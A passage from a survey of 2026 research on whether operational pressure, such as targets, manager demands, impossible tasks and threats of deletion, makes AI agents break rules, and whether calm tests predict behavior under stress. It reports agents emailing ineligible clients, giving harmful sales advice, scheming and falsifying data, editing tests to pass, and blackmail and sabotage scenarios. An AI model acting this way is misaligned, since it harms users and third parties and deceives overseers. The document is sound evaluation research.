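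The twelve models tested include several from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Their violation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, and nine of the twelve were at 25% or higher. Newer models weren't reliably better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues found that the rate had gone up in four product families and down in five. Because the test had only 40 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7's true failure rate across scenarios of this kind could be as high as 8.8%.

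Turning the incentive into an order raised the average violation rate only slightly, from 29.2% to 33.5%. Eight models did worse under orders, and one had no violations in either version. Three did better, including GPT-5.5, whose rate fell from 25% to 17.5%.

Both versions contain a target, so the comparison only shows the effect of stating it more forcefully and can't establish that pressure hardly matters. Measuring the effect of having a target at all would require a third version in which the agent screens the patients and reports the number, whatever it is. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark is for comparing models and can't estimate how often such incidents happen in real use.

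### Orders to sell

In *The Missing Red Line*, published in March 2026, Petrova and Burden tested eight models as sales assistants, with and without commercial pressure. They wrote 32 scenarios in which the more profitable products are also more dangerous for the customer, such as a sugary supplement offered to a diabetic. Each scenario has five versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives to a model. The mildest describes a neutral assistant with no commercial goal. The next three ask the assistant, in turn, to help customers find suitable products, to meet sales targets, and to maximize revenue. The most extreme says that only revenue counts and that the assistant should leave out warnings that might make a customer hesitate.

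One language model played the customer and another scored the assistant's behavior from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (fully harmful). Its scores agreed fairly closely with those of human raters (correlation 0.84). The average score was 1.08 with the neutral prompt, and Petrova and Burden report that the extreme prompt raised it by 504%. The share of "catastrophic" conversations, those scoring 7 or more, was 0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2% for GPT-5.2 and 41% for Grok 4.1, the highest of the models tested.

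The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain. A 504% increase from 1.08 would put the average score at about 6.5, which is hard to reconcile with catastrophic rates that average about 22% across the eight models. For both figures to be right, nearly all the other conversations would have to score just under 7, including those of the two models that almost never failed.

The extreme prompt also combines pressure with an order to withhold safety information, so a model that obeys is partly just following instructions. That is a different failure from inventing a shortcut to meet a target. The milder prompts are better evidence of what pressure does, and some of the worst conversations came from them. Told only to help customers find suitable products, Grok 4.1 coached a health influencer on promoting a supplement as a "natural insulin alternative" to people with type 1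 diabetes, who die without insulin.

Models sometimes failed in calm conditions too. The neutral prompt told Mistral Large to put customers' safety first, but the model still helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria and invented an exchange program to fool the parents. Given the low average, failures like this must have been rare.

Petrova and Burden rated each scenario by how much harm could result, from minor to critical. None of the eight models became significantly safer as the potential harm increased, and five became significantly worse.

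### A manager who wants a bigger number

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested an agent on a routine office task, which is closer to most real pressure than a collapsing company or an order to hide side effects. The agent works at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager and has to email a quarterly update to clients. The firm has 415 contacts, but the agent may write only to existing clients who count as professional investors and have agreed to receive marketing. In the version with few eligible contacts, 14 people qualify.

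A manager then complains, up to six times, that the agent isn't reaching enough people. The manager never names a group to add or lifts a rule. In the strongest message, the manager asks for "a serious number by end of day". This setup follows the approach of Scheurer and colleagues. According to Voroshilov's summary of their results, they found that the total amount of pressure mattered more than any single source.

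Voroshilov mostly used a single model from DeepSeek. In ten runs without pressure, it applied all three rules from its first search and never widened its audience, although messy records led it to email a few people whose eligibility it couldn't prove. It deliberately contacted ineligible people in 2 of 15 runs after three messages from the manager, and in 4 of 15 after six.

Those are small numbers. If pressure had no effect, all four failures would still fall in the 15 runs with six messages, rather than the ten calm ones, about one time in nine. The searches give much stronger evidence. In all 15 pressured runs, the agent made at least one search that dropped one of the rules, which sometimes added more than 200 ineligible people to the results. It usually looked at the longer list and decided not to use it. An evaluator who counted only the emails would have missed most of the change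 in behavior.

Voroshilov also ran the six-message version with a vague prompt, which said only that the agent helps with client communications and reporting. The agent then contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs, and in one run it wrote to 220 people. The paper's summary compares this with 2 of 15, but that figure comes from the three-message version, and the comparable six-message figure is 4 of 15.

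The difference is still large, but it shows the effect of writing the rules down, and pressure may have had little to do with it. An agent that hasn't been told the rules might email everyone even without pressure. Voroshilov lists no condition that uses the vague prompt without pressure, so this remains possible.

The firm's data also affected which rule the agent relaxed. When many clients had agreed to marketing but weren't confirmed as professional investors, it relaxed the investor rule. When consent was the main obstacle, it relaxed the consent rule in every run. Two companies could therefore break different laws while using the same agent under the same instructions and pressure.

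### Long tasks, failing tools and scarce resources

In all of these experiments, someone tells the agent to hurry or to aim higher. Pressure can also come from the task itself. Jiang and Tang tested this in a pilot study with TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips within a budget and other limits. In one version, the agent had to work for more than 50 steps without feedback, instead of the usual 10 to 20. In the other, the tools sometimes returned temporary errors, incomplete results or badly formatted text.

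Both changes reduced the share of limits that the agents respected. The share fell more for the user's specific requirements, such as the budget, room rules and type of food, than for common-sense ones. Agents often still produced a plausible itinerary, but it no longer matched what the user had asked for.

This is good evidence that results from short, smooth tests don't carry over to long, messy ones. It's weaker evidence about what models are inclined to do. An agent that picks the wrong restaurant at step 60 may have forgotten the request or lost track after an error. Breaking a rule this way may leave the user just as badly off as breaking it deliberately, but preventing it requires a more capable agent, not necessarily a more scrupulous one.

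Jiang and Tang made the conflict explicit in their main experiments. Besides the travel planner that can't meet its deadline without a forbidden flight, they adapted two benchmarks of web browsing and tool use and added a medical scenario. *Agentic Pressure* (2026), which uses the same framework, describes the measures. One is the share of rules that the agent satisfies over the whole run. Another is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 5, of how strongly the agent, in its written reasoning, makes excuses for breaking a rule.

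Jiang and Tang found that agents gave up safety to complete the task, and that models with stronger reasoning did so faster because they were better at justifying it. Forgetting is a less likely explanation here, since the agents discussed the rule before they broke it. But the trip in the forbidden flight scenario was both urgent and impossible without breaking the rule. To separate the two effects, an evaluator would also need to test an equally urgent trip that the agent could make by train.

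### Changing one thing at a time

Two experiments from late 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of pressure. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested five models with every combination of three factors: whether the limits on the agent were intact or degraded, whether an unsafe option was available, and whether the agent was under extra pressure to reach its goal. It measured loss of control, which included the agent exceeding its authority, publishing something after being ordered to stop, and falsely reporting that a task was complete.

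Averaged over all the combinations, pressure raised the rate of loss of control by only 3.2 percentage points, while degraded limits raised it by 22.8 points and the availability of an unsafe option by 32.2. But when the limits were degraded and an unsafe option was available, pressure raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%. If the combinations were equally common in the test, pressure raised the rate by an average of about half a point in the other three. An evaluator could therefore accurately report that pressure adds 11 points or almost nothing, depending on the situations tested. PropensityBench always offers an unsafe option and never a safe one that works, which may partly explain why its increase is so large.

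*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compared sources of pressure in five simulated financial scenarios. The eight models broke the rules 10.1% to 29.5% of the time, averaging 17.6%, when they were pursuing their task and nobody asked for a violation. The average rose to 24.8% when other characters in the simulation pressed them to break a rule. Five models broke the rules more often under this pressure, GPT-5.4-mini stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke them slightly less often.

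Some of the rule-breaking that nobody requested may also have come from pressure, since a financial target can put pressure on an agent even when no person does. In one case, every model refused when the user explicitly asked it to exceed a limit, so all of them would have passed a test that only checks for refusals. But several exceeded the limit when they only had a target for returns, possibly because an explicit request makes it obvious that there is something to refuse.

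### What has been studied, and what hasn't

Researchers have the most evidence on pressure that arrives as text, especially targets and demands from managers. They have tested these on dozens of models, in fields from medicine to finance, and found violations in most of the models. They have also studied threats to replace the agent, both in the blackmail experiments and as one of PropensityBench's six kinds of pressure, where the average score was 45.3%. A separate and much larger literature covers attacks by users and outsiders.

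There is much less evidence on real shortages. PropensityBench tells the agent that its computing power or memory is running out, but still gives it the same 12 turns in each round. An agent that actually ran out of steps or money halfway through a task might behave differently, and might not notice until it was too late to stop safely. The effect of failing tools is also less well understood than the number of tests using them suggests, because PropensityBench has no runs with a working tool for comparison.

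Difficult but feasible tasks have also received little attention. Many of these scenarios make honest success impossible, which helps reveal what an agent will do when it must either cheat or fail. In ordinary work, a deadline is more often tight than hopeless, and a tool that fails may work again an hour later. A model that cheats when honest success is impossible might be patient when it is possible, or it might cut corners in both cases. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) has a design that could help compare these situations. It starts with an ordinary version of each of seven tasks, adds controlled pressure, and checks what the agent did to the system instead of relying on a judge's opinion.

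None of these experiments varies operational pressure and an outside attack independently in the same task. An agent that is behind schedule, with half its tools down, may be more likely to follow a malicious instruction in an email that seems to offer a quick fix. Real outages and attacks can easily coincide, and an attacker who knows about an outage has good reason to attack then.

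## Do models that do well in calm tests also do well under stress?

Pressure makes most models break rules more often, but someone choosing between models needs to know whether the one that behaves best in a calm test is still the best under stress. Few experiments have tested the same models on the same tasks in both conditions. In those that have, the models' ranking under stress partly matches their ranking in calm tests, but their misbehavior rates differ.

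### Twelve models with and without pressure

PropensityBench has a calm score and a pressured score for each of twelve models. The calm score below is how often a model used the forbidden tool before any pressure message arrived. The pressured score is how often it had used the tool by the end of the run. Models are ranked on each score, with 1 as the safest, and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks.

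| Model | Calm score | Calm rank | Pressured score | Pressured rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 1 | 10.5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 2 | 12.2% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 3 | 77.8% | 11 | −8 | 64 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 4 | 46.1% | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 5 | 22.9% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 6 | 15.8% | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 7 | 55.4% | 7 | 0 | 0 |
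| o3-mini | 15.6% | 8 | 33.2% | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 9 | 68.0% | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 10 | 79.0% | 12 | −2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 11 | 66.5% | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 12 | 75.2% | 10 | 2 | 4 |

Sehwag and colleagues publish these scores but no correlation between the two rankings, so what follows is an independent calculation from their numbers. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. For *n* models without ties, the formula is:

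*ρ = 1 − (6 × sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))*

The squared differences add up to 104, so:

*ρ = 1 − (6 × 104) / (12 × 143) = 1 − 624 / 1,716 ≈ 0.64*

In 50 of the 66 possible pairs of models in the table (76%), the model with the better calm score also did better under pressure, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for much of the disagreement between the calm and stress rankings. Re-ranking the other eleven models without it reduces the sum of squared rank differences to 28 and raises ρ to about 0.87. But there is no good reason to leave it out, because evaluators are worried about models that look safe in calm conditions and fail under pressure.

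Twelve models is also a very small sample. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from just above 0 to about 0.9, and even forty models would only narrow it to roughly 0.4 to 0.8. These intervals assume that the models are independent, which is doubtful because seven of the twelve come from OpenAI or Google. *Safety, or Just Capability?* shows how a small sample can mislead. Two safety benchmarks were negatively correlated across seven models (ρ = −0.64), but the correlation disappeared (ρ = 0.02) when the comparison included 18 models.

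### Similar calm scores, very different stressed scores

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash have almost the same calm score, 3.6% and 3.7%. Scores vary by more than this difference when the test is repeated, so a calm test can't be used to distinguish these two models. Under pressure, Claude Sonnet 4 used the forbidden tool in 12.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 77.8%.

No single factor converts these calm scores into scores under pressure. Under pressure, the score rose by a factor of 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, 21 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and only 1.3 for Qwen 3 8B, which was already failing most of the time in calm tests.

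A bad calm score predicted a model's pressured score much better than a good one did. The four models with calm scores above 36% all had pressured scores between 66% and 79%, while the five with calm scores below 5% had pressured scores anywhere from 10.5% to 77.8%. One plausible explanation is that a model can get a good calm score either because it gives the rule a lot of weight or because it has little reason to break it. A model that breaks the rule even without pressure gives it little weight.

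### How much of the agreement is built in?

PropensityBench counts a failure in the calm first round toward both the calm and pressured scores, which makes the two rankings agree more than they otherwise would. In that round, Qwen 3 8B failed 57.8% of tasks, so its pressured score would have been at least that high even if it had never failed under pressure.

Subtracting the calm score from the pressured score leaves the failures that came later. The rank correlation between the calm score and these added failures is only about 0.16, but this understates the link because a model that fails often in the calm round has fewer tasks left to fail. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining tasks that each model went on to fail, which was 9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 77% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41% for Qwen 3 8B. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between this share and the calm score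 is about 0.41, which is still positive but considerably weaker than 0.64.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* avoids this problem by running its simulated financial tasks separately for each condition, although the "calm" version still gives the agent a target. When nobody asked for a violation, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules 13.8% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 22.9%. When other characters pressed the agents to break a rule, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 26.9% while GPT-5.4-mini stayed at 22.7%. GPT-5.4 did better than both in each condition, with 11.4% when calm and 9.4% under pressure. Here too, a model that did well in the calm test also did well under pressure, but the calm test ranked the other two in the wrong order.

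### Do different pressured tests agree?

Model rankings can be much more similar between two pressured tests than between a pressured test and a calm one. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name, every model's score under pressure rose, but the ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 between the two sets of pressured scores.

Petrova and Burden (2026) found a similar pattern over a much wider range of behavior in *Pressure Reveals Character*. They tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, grouped into honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness to attack, acceptance of human control, and scheming. The scenarios put the model under some strain, such as conflicting instructions or a user who keeps pushing over several turns. In one, a user claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw a sound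 criticism of a business plan. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84).

Models that did well on one behavior tended to do well on the others. Petrova and Burden summarized this with a common factor, a single number per model that explains as much as possible of the variation in all 37 scores. Psychologists use the same idea to explain why people who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on arithmetic. The factor explained 60% of the variation, and the next factor explained only 8%. If the behaviors were unrelated, the largest factor in a sample this small would usually explain less than about 14%.

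This is good evidence that a model's results on some of these scenarios help predict its results on others. It doesn't show that calm results predict pressured ones, because the benchmark has no calm versions of its scenarios. Suppose models differ a lot in how well they resist pressure, and this resistance is unrelated to how they behave in calm conditions. All 37 pressured scores would still rise and fall together, since they all depend on resistance to pressure, but a calm test would predict none of them. To rule this out, an evaluator would have to run calm and pressured versions of the same scenarios on the same models.

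The common factor may also reflect things other than safety. It correlated at 0.72 with a general measure of capability in the 19 models that had both scores, so capability could account for about half of its variation. Petrova and Burden add that developers may train for all these behaviors at once. The result is also less stable because there were fewer models than behaviors. Self-preservation was the one clear exception to the pattern and was almost unrelated to the factor (−0.11), so a high overall score is no reason to expect a model to accept being shut down.

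Some of the agreement probably comes from using one scoring method throughout. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, and benchmarks with a similar format sometimes agreed better than benchmarks with a similar subject. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) looked for common factors in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation but fitted the data poorly, so the paper used three. The largest was roughly how strict a model is about refusing requests, and it was nearly unrelated to one of the other two.

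### Testing the same behavior in both conditions

A calm test seems to predict behavior under stress better when it measures the behavior that the stress is likely to affect. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared three agent benchmarks with two harder tests. The strongest correlation was between AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and a set of forbidden requests wrapped in jailbreaks. It was 0.72 across 19 models after adjusting for general knowledge, though the uncertainty is large, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so models that often complied in one also tended to comply in the other.

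AgentHarm was much worse at predicting whether a model would avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional company scenarios where nobody asks for anything harmful, with an adjusted correlation of only 0.13. The correlations were somewhat higher for the other two benchmarks, at 0.28 for a test of prompt injection and 0.37 for a test of how well models recognize harmless behavior. None of the three was statistically distinguishable from zero, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Even so, these results give developers little basis for using AgentHarm to choose a model that won't blackmail anyone.

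Combining different behaviors into one score can hide a relationship between tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared a fixed set of safety tests with newly generated attack prompts. The overall model rankings showed almost no correlation (ρ = −0.04), because the fixed set also tested whether models could label harmful content. When the comparison included only tests of refusal, the correlation rose to 0.85. Many of those fixed prompts were already adversarial, so this is mostly evidence that model rankings can hold under new attacks, and weaker evidence that calm tests predict behavior under stress.

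The same pattern appears when further training changes a model's behavior. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that most of seven safety benchmarks failed to predict how misaligned a model would become after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in settings it could exploit. A sycophancy benchmark, which measures how readily a model adopts the user's opinions, did predict this, but only where the exploit depended on guessing what the user wanted.

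### Asking models how they would behave

The easiest calm test to run is to ask a model what it would do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, studied when the answers are informative. They gave eleven models questionnaires and then tested them on four tasks: a card game about risk, a test of whether the model gives in to social pressure, a test of honest confidence, and a test of implicit bias. They repeated this for each model under 54 combinations of settings and instructions. The correlations therefore show whether a model's behavior changes along with its answers, but not which model is safest.

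Broad personality questions, such as whether the model sees itself as cautious, predicted almost nothing about its behavior. Specific questions about the task predicted its behavior much better. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for the three tasks other than implicit bias, about as high as in similar studies of people.

But a model that can see its earlier answers may just be acting consistently with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues moved the task to a separate conversation, the correlation for honesty fell from 0.67 to 0.53, and the one for giving in to social pressure fell from 0.47 to about zero. Across all the tasks, only two of the eleven models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive correlation. On the implicit bias test, there was still a relationship, but models showed more bias under the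 settings where they stated a stronger intention to avoid it.

The questionnaire failed to predict how the models would respond to social pressure because their behavior differed between the two conversations, even though they described themselves similarly in both. A better questionnaire wouldn't fix that, because there was no stable behavior to predict. Operational pressure also changes the context in which a model acts, so an evaluator should check that a behavior is stable across calm conversations before using it to predict behavior under stress.

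### Can a formula predict the level?

There is some evidence that misbehavior rates in one setting can predict rates in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five fairly small models to give either unsafe or flattering answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they did the same in others, such as home repairs. A persona here means a consistent pattern of behavior of this kind. The rates in the two domains roughly followed this equation, where *G* is the same function as in the Basel capital formula:

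*G(rate in new domain) = a + b × G(rate in training domain)*

The intercept *a* and slope *b* depend on the pair of domains, but the same line often worked for several models. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four of the five models and used it to predict the fifth. It explained a median of 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice. There were exceptions, such as unsafe advice that spread from extreme sports to medicine, where the slope was 0.16 for one model and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the rest.

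With a fixed correlation, the Basel formula is also a line of this kind, because it adds a constant to *G(PD)* and rescales the result to get the bad-year value of *G*. If plotting AI models' stressed misbehavior rates against their calm rates put them all on one such line, a calm test would predict both how the models rank under stress and how often each one misbehaves.

Calm scores don't reliably predict stress scores for the PropensityBench models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash have nearly the same calm score, so any line that predicts stress scores from calm scores would give them nearly the same forecast, which would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Mukherjee and colleagues had more favorable conditions, because they deliberately trained the same behavior into every model and applied no pressure. They also needed results from both domains to fit their line. An evaluator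 who wanted to forecast behavior under stress this way would first have to stress test several similar models.

### When a calm ranking is usable evidence

Small differences in a calm ranking mean little, because they can change with the benchmark or the way responses are scored. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, six of the 13 models kept nearly the same rank across benchmarks and scorers, while those in the middle moved much more, one of them by nine places. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using twelve versions of the instructions given to the judge model. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank, but several in the middle did. An evaluator should therefore check that a gap between models remains with a different judge before expecting to see it under deadline pressure.

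Models that all score well need more testing before they can be ranked reliably. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, every model did well when it answered each prompt only a few times, but differences appeared when the models answered the same prompts many times. Repetition can reveal rare failures in calm conditions, but it can't show how a model reacts to pressure that the prompts don't contain.

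The most direct check is whether a ranking holds on tasks that weren't used to produce it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging rankings of agents this way, using held-out tasks, different types of equipment and reworded requests. It cites a competition in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. On the planning track, the public ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking on hidden tasks, although scores fell by an average of 11 points. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 entries, the plausible range was −0.64 to 0.45. These rankings measured job performance, not safety, and Patel and colleagues haven't yet run the larger study they propose.

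The same check would work for safety. An evaluator could rank a few dozen models in calm conditions, test them again under stress, and see whether the order holds for the behavior and kind of stress that matter. If it does, a calm score is reasonable evidence of how a similar new model would behave under stress. It would be weaker evidence for a model from a new developer or one trained differently.

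Without such a check, a calm ranking is most useful for ruling models out. In PropensityBench, rejecting every model with a calm score above 36% would have removed four of the five worst models under pressure. The fifth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had the third-best calm score of the twelve. A customer would need to test the remaining models under stress to choose among them.

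## Why does pressure change behavior in some tests and not in others?

In some experiments, models put under pressure show almost no misbehavior. Knowing why would let evaluators judge which results from calm tests are likely to hold under stress. The reason may be whether the agent has an honest way out, how dangerous the forbidden option looks, what happens inside the model, or what its safety training covered. Researchers have deliberately changed each of these and seen behavior change, which is good evidence that each one matters, but how much they explain the differences between studies is still mostly conjecture.

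### Experiments that found little

In March 2026, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested agents for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that an agent's overseers would reject (*Understanding when and why agents scheme*). They built four realistic settings in which an agent could do its work honestly but also had a chance to protect itself, acquire resources or prevent changes to its goals. They ran each test 100 times (50 in one setting) and counted the runs in which the agent secretly took the harmful action.

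Scheming rates were close to zero, even when the incentives to scheme were strongest. The one exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed in three of 100 runs of a budgeting task. In those runs, the agent worked out that deleting itself was the cheapest option, then falsified data in its summary for the user. Samples of this size can't rule out rare scheming, because a model that schemes in none of 100 runs could still have a true rate of about 3%.

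Hopman and colleagues then added short passages to the system prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue its goals. Passages from earlier scheming tests raised Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate in the budgeting task from 3% to 91%. With these passages, Grok 4 schemed in all four settings, though only in 3% to 20% of runs. Passages from real products, such as the coding tools Cursor and Codex, mostly had little effect. But one from Comet, a web browser with an AI agent, raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%, and the model cited the passage's wording to justify deceiving the user.

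With a rate that high, Hopman and colleagues could measure the effect of changing other parts of the setup.

| Setup (Gemini 3 Pro with the Comet passage) | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 59% |
| Threat of replacement instead of deletion | 3% |
| Agent's analysis no longer decides the outcome | 7% |
| All incentives low | 1% |
| No file-editing tool | 7% |
| No tools at all | 63% |

The threat of deletion had a very large effect here, but only when the prompt included the added passage. Without the passage, Gemini 3 Pro rarely schemed even when it faced deletion. An evaluator who tested only one version of the prompt would therefore have reached a different conclusion about threats depending on which version they used. *The Missing Boundary* found a similar interaction, in which pressure mattered mainly when the limits on an agent were weak and it had an unsafe option.

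The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also found little. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and three Claude models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The assistant had to help monitor or change a model, for example by making it less inclined to protect itself, and could sabotage the project by quietly doing poor work. In some versions, the assistant was working on itself, which Souly and colleagues treat as a threat of replacement.

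No sabotage was confirmed. A language model acting as judge flagged a few runs, but every one in the sample that people read was a false alarm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused openly, arguing, for instance, that models should be able to report wrongdoing. How often they refused depended mostly on the purpose of the research, and removing the threat of replacement made no difference overall.

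That is only weak evidence that threats don't matter, because the threat was indirect. Even in the version without the threat, the assistant could suspect that the other model was its successor. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a shorter summary of the work, adds that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when confident of success, which these tests might not catch.

*AutoHoney* separates urgency from other kinds of pressure. It placed opportunities to scheme in four real codebases and used the system prompt or documents in the code to give models a goal that conflicted with their task. The presence of such a goal, the intensity of the threat and the scope of the task all strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect. What the goal was mattered less than whether the model had one, and even a goal of promoting mechanical pencils produced substantial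 scheming.

A deadline may matter more when it gives the agent a reason to break the rule. An agent that is short of time can finish sooner by skipping a safety check, but not by scheming toward an unrelated goal such as promoting pencils. Urgency could therefore affect shortcuts much more than scheming. This is a guess, because nobody has compared the two on the same models.

The quality of the evidence is another reason for caution. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) audited 19 studies of eight properties that could make AI systems hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured the right thing, covered it fully, and would generalize to real use (external validity). No study had high external validity. The team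 judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, and they point out that null results attract less attention. Pressure therefore probably causes misbehavior less often than the best-known experiments suggest. But the experiments that find little effect also use simulated companies or artificial goals, so they don't establish that models are safe in real use. The audit covers models only up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues warn that its conclusions may not hold for more capable ones.

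### Does the agent have an honest way out?

In PropensityBench the safe tool never works, and in the benchmark with unreachable targets, honest work never meets them. The agents that Hopman and colleagues tested could finish their task honestly. This difference might explain why the first two experiments found so much more misbehavior, but the experiments also used different models, tasks and scoring. A fair test would keep those the same and change only whether the agent can succeed without misbehaving.

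*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a test of this kind for programming tasks. Software developers usually check code with automatic tests. Zhong and colleagues altered these tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function that identifies prime numbers to reject 7. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that recognized the tested case and returned the answer the test required.

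Zhong and colleagues let the agent submit up to ten times and gave it feedback after each failure. The prompt told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, but the program still required it to complete a fixed number of turns. In one set of large, realistic tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time and o3 49%. When the agent was then given a phrase it could submit to ask for human help, which ended the run immediately, cheating fell to 9% for GPT-5 and 12% for o3.

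Shorter runs could explain some of that drop, since an agent that has stopped can't cheat later. But allowing several submissions instead of one raised the average cheating rate across models only from 33% to 38%, so shorter runs probably don't explain most of it. The drop is good causal evidence that a working exit reduces cheating by these two models. The exit had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time without it.

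PropensityBench gives agents no such exit. GPT-4o gave up in 52.1% of rounds because it judged that it couldn't finish the task safely, the highest rate of the twelve models, but Sehwag and colleagues sent it the next message anyway. When it failed, it did so after an average of nearly six messages, later than any other model. If giving up had ended the run, its score under pressure would probably have been lower.

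Models can also abandon a refusal without threats or deadlines. In one version of the AISI tests, the assistant worked alone, and an automatic notice asked it to continue whenever it stopped before declaring the task complete. After two or three notices, Claude models that had refused sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and started work. This broke no rule, because the task was legitimate, but it supports the suspicion that some PropensityBench failures come from repeated requests rather than the content of the messages.

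A model's behavior doesn't depend only on whether it has an honest way out. In the blackmail tests, the agent could have kept answering email and accepted its replacement, but some models blackmailed an executive anyway. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in the 40 scenarios with performance targets, including those where honest work could not succeed.

### How dangerous does the forbidden option look?

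The clearest evidence that appearances affect behavior comes from PropensityBench, where giving tools harmless names raised o4-mini's score under pressure from 15.8% to 59.3%. In one scenario, Sehwag and colleagues renamed "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode". The tool and the warning about it stayed the same, so the new names must have caused the increase.

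The effect varied a lot between models. The score rose by 35 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 30 for o3, but by less than 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash had less room to get worse because it was already failing 78% of tasks, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. As a share of the tasks each model had previously passed, the increase was about 52% for o4-mini and about 4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

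Sehwag and colleagues call this "shallow alignment", meaning that the models react to alarming words and don't reason enough about consequences. A harmless name could also be evidence that the tool is acceptable, which the model has to weigh against the warning. The scores fit both interpretations. In either case, a test that gives forbidden tools alarming names will underestimate misbehavior in a workplace where dangerous tools have bland names.

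It's also unclear how much the name and the pressure reinforce each other. With harmless names, failures came after an average of 1.5 messages, compared with 2.5 with the alarming ones. But the published calm score uses only the alarming names, so we can't tell from it how often models would use the renamed tool without pressure.

Small details had similar effects in other experiments. Hopman and colleagues expected less scheming when the user promised to read the agent's spreadsheet later, because the agent would be more likely to get caught. Instead, scheming increased by up to 25% in some versions. The models' written reasoning suggests that the mention of a later review drew their attention to the chance to edit the spreadsheet first. Hopman and colleagues conclude that associations of this kind drive the behavior more than a coherent strategy does.

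The wording of the rules also affects behavior, but how much depends on the task. On the simpler programming tasks in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with a loosely worded prompt and 1% of the time with one that told it to stop and report faulty tests. On the larger tasks, a similar change reduced cheating only from 66% to 54%. An instruction that almost eliminates a problem in a simple test may reduce it much less in realistic work.

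### Representations of desperation

Pressure has to affect the model's internal computation before it can affect what the model does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this computation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, such as calm or desperation, with 1,200 stories for each. Then they fed the stories back to the model and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They calculated a pattern for each emotion:

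*emotion vector = average activations in stories about that emotion − average activations across all the emotions*

They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text. To check the result, they gave the model messages that differed only in a number, such as the dose of Tylenol a user had taken. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, so the vectors respond to more than emotional words.

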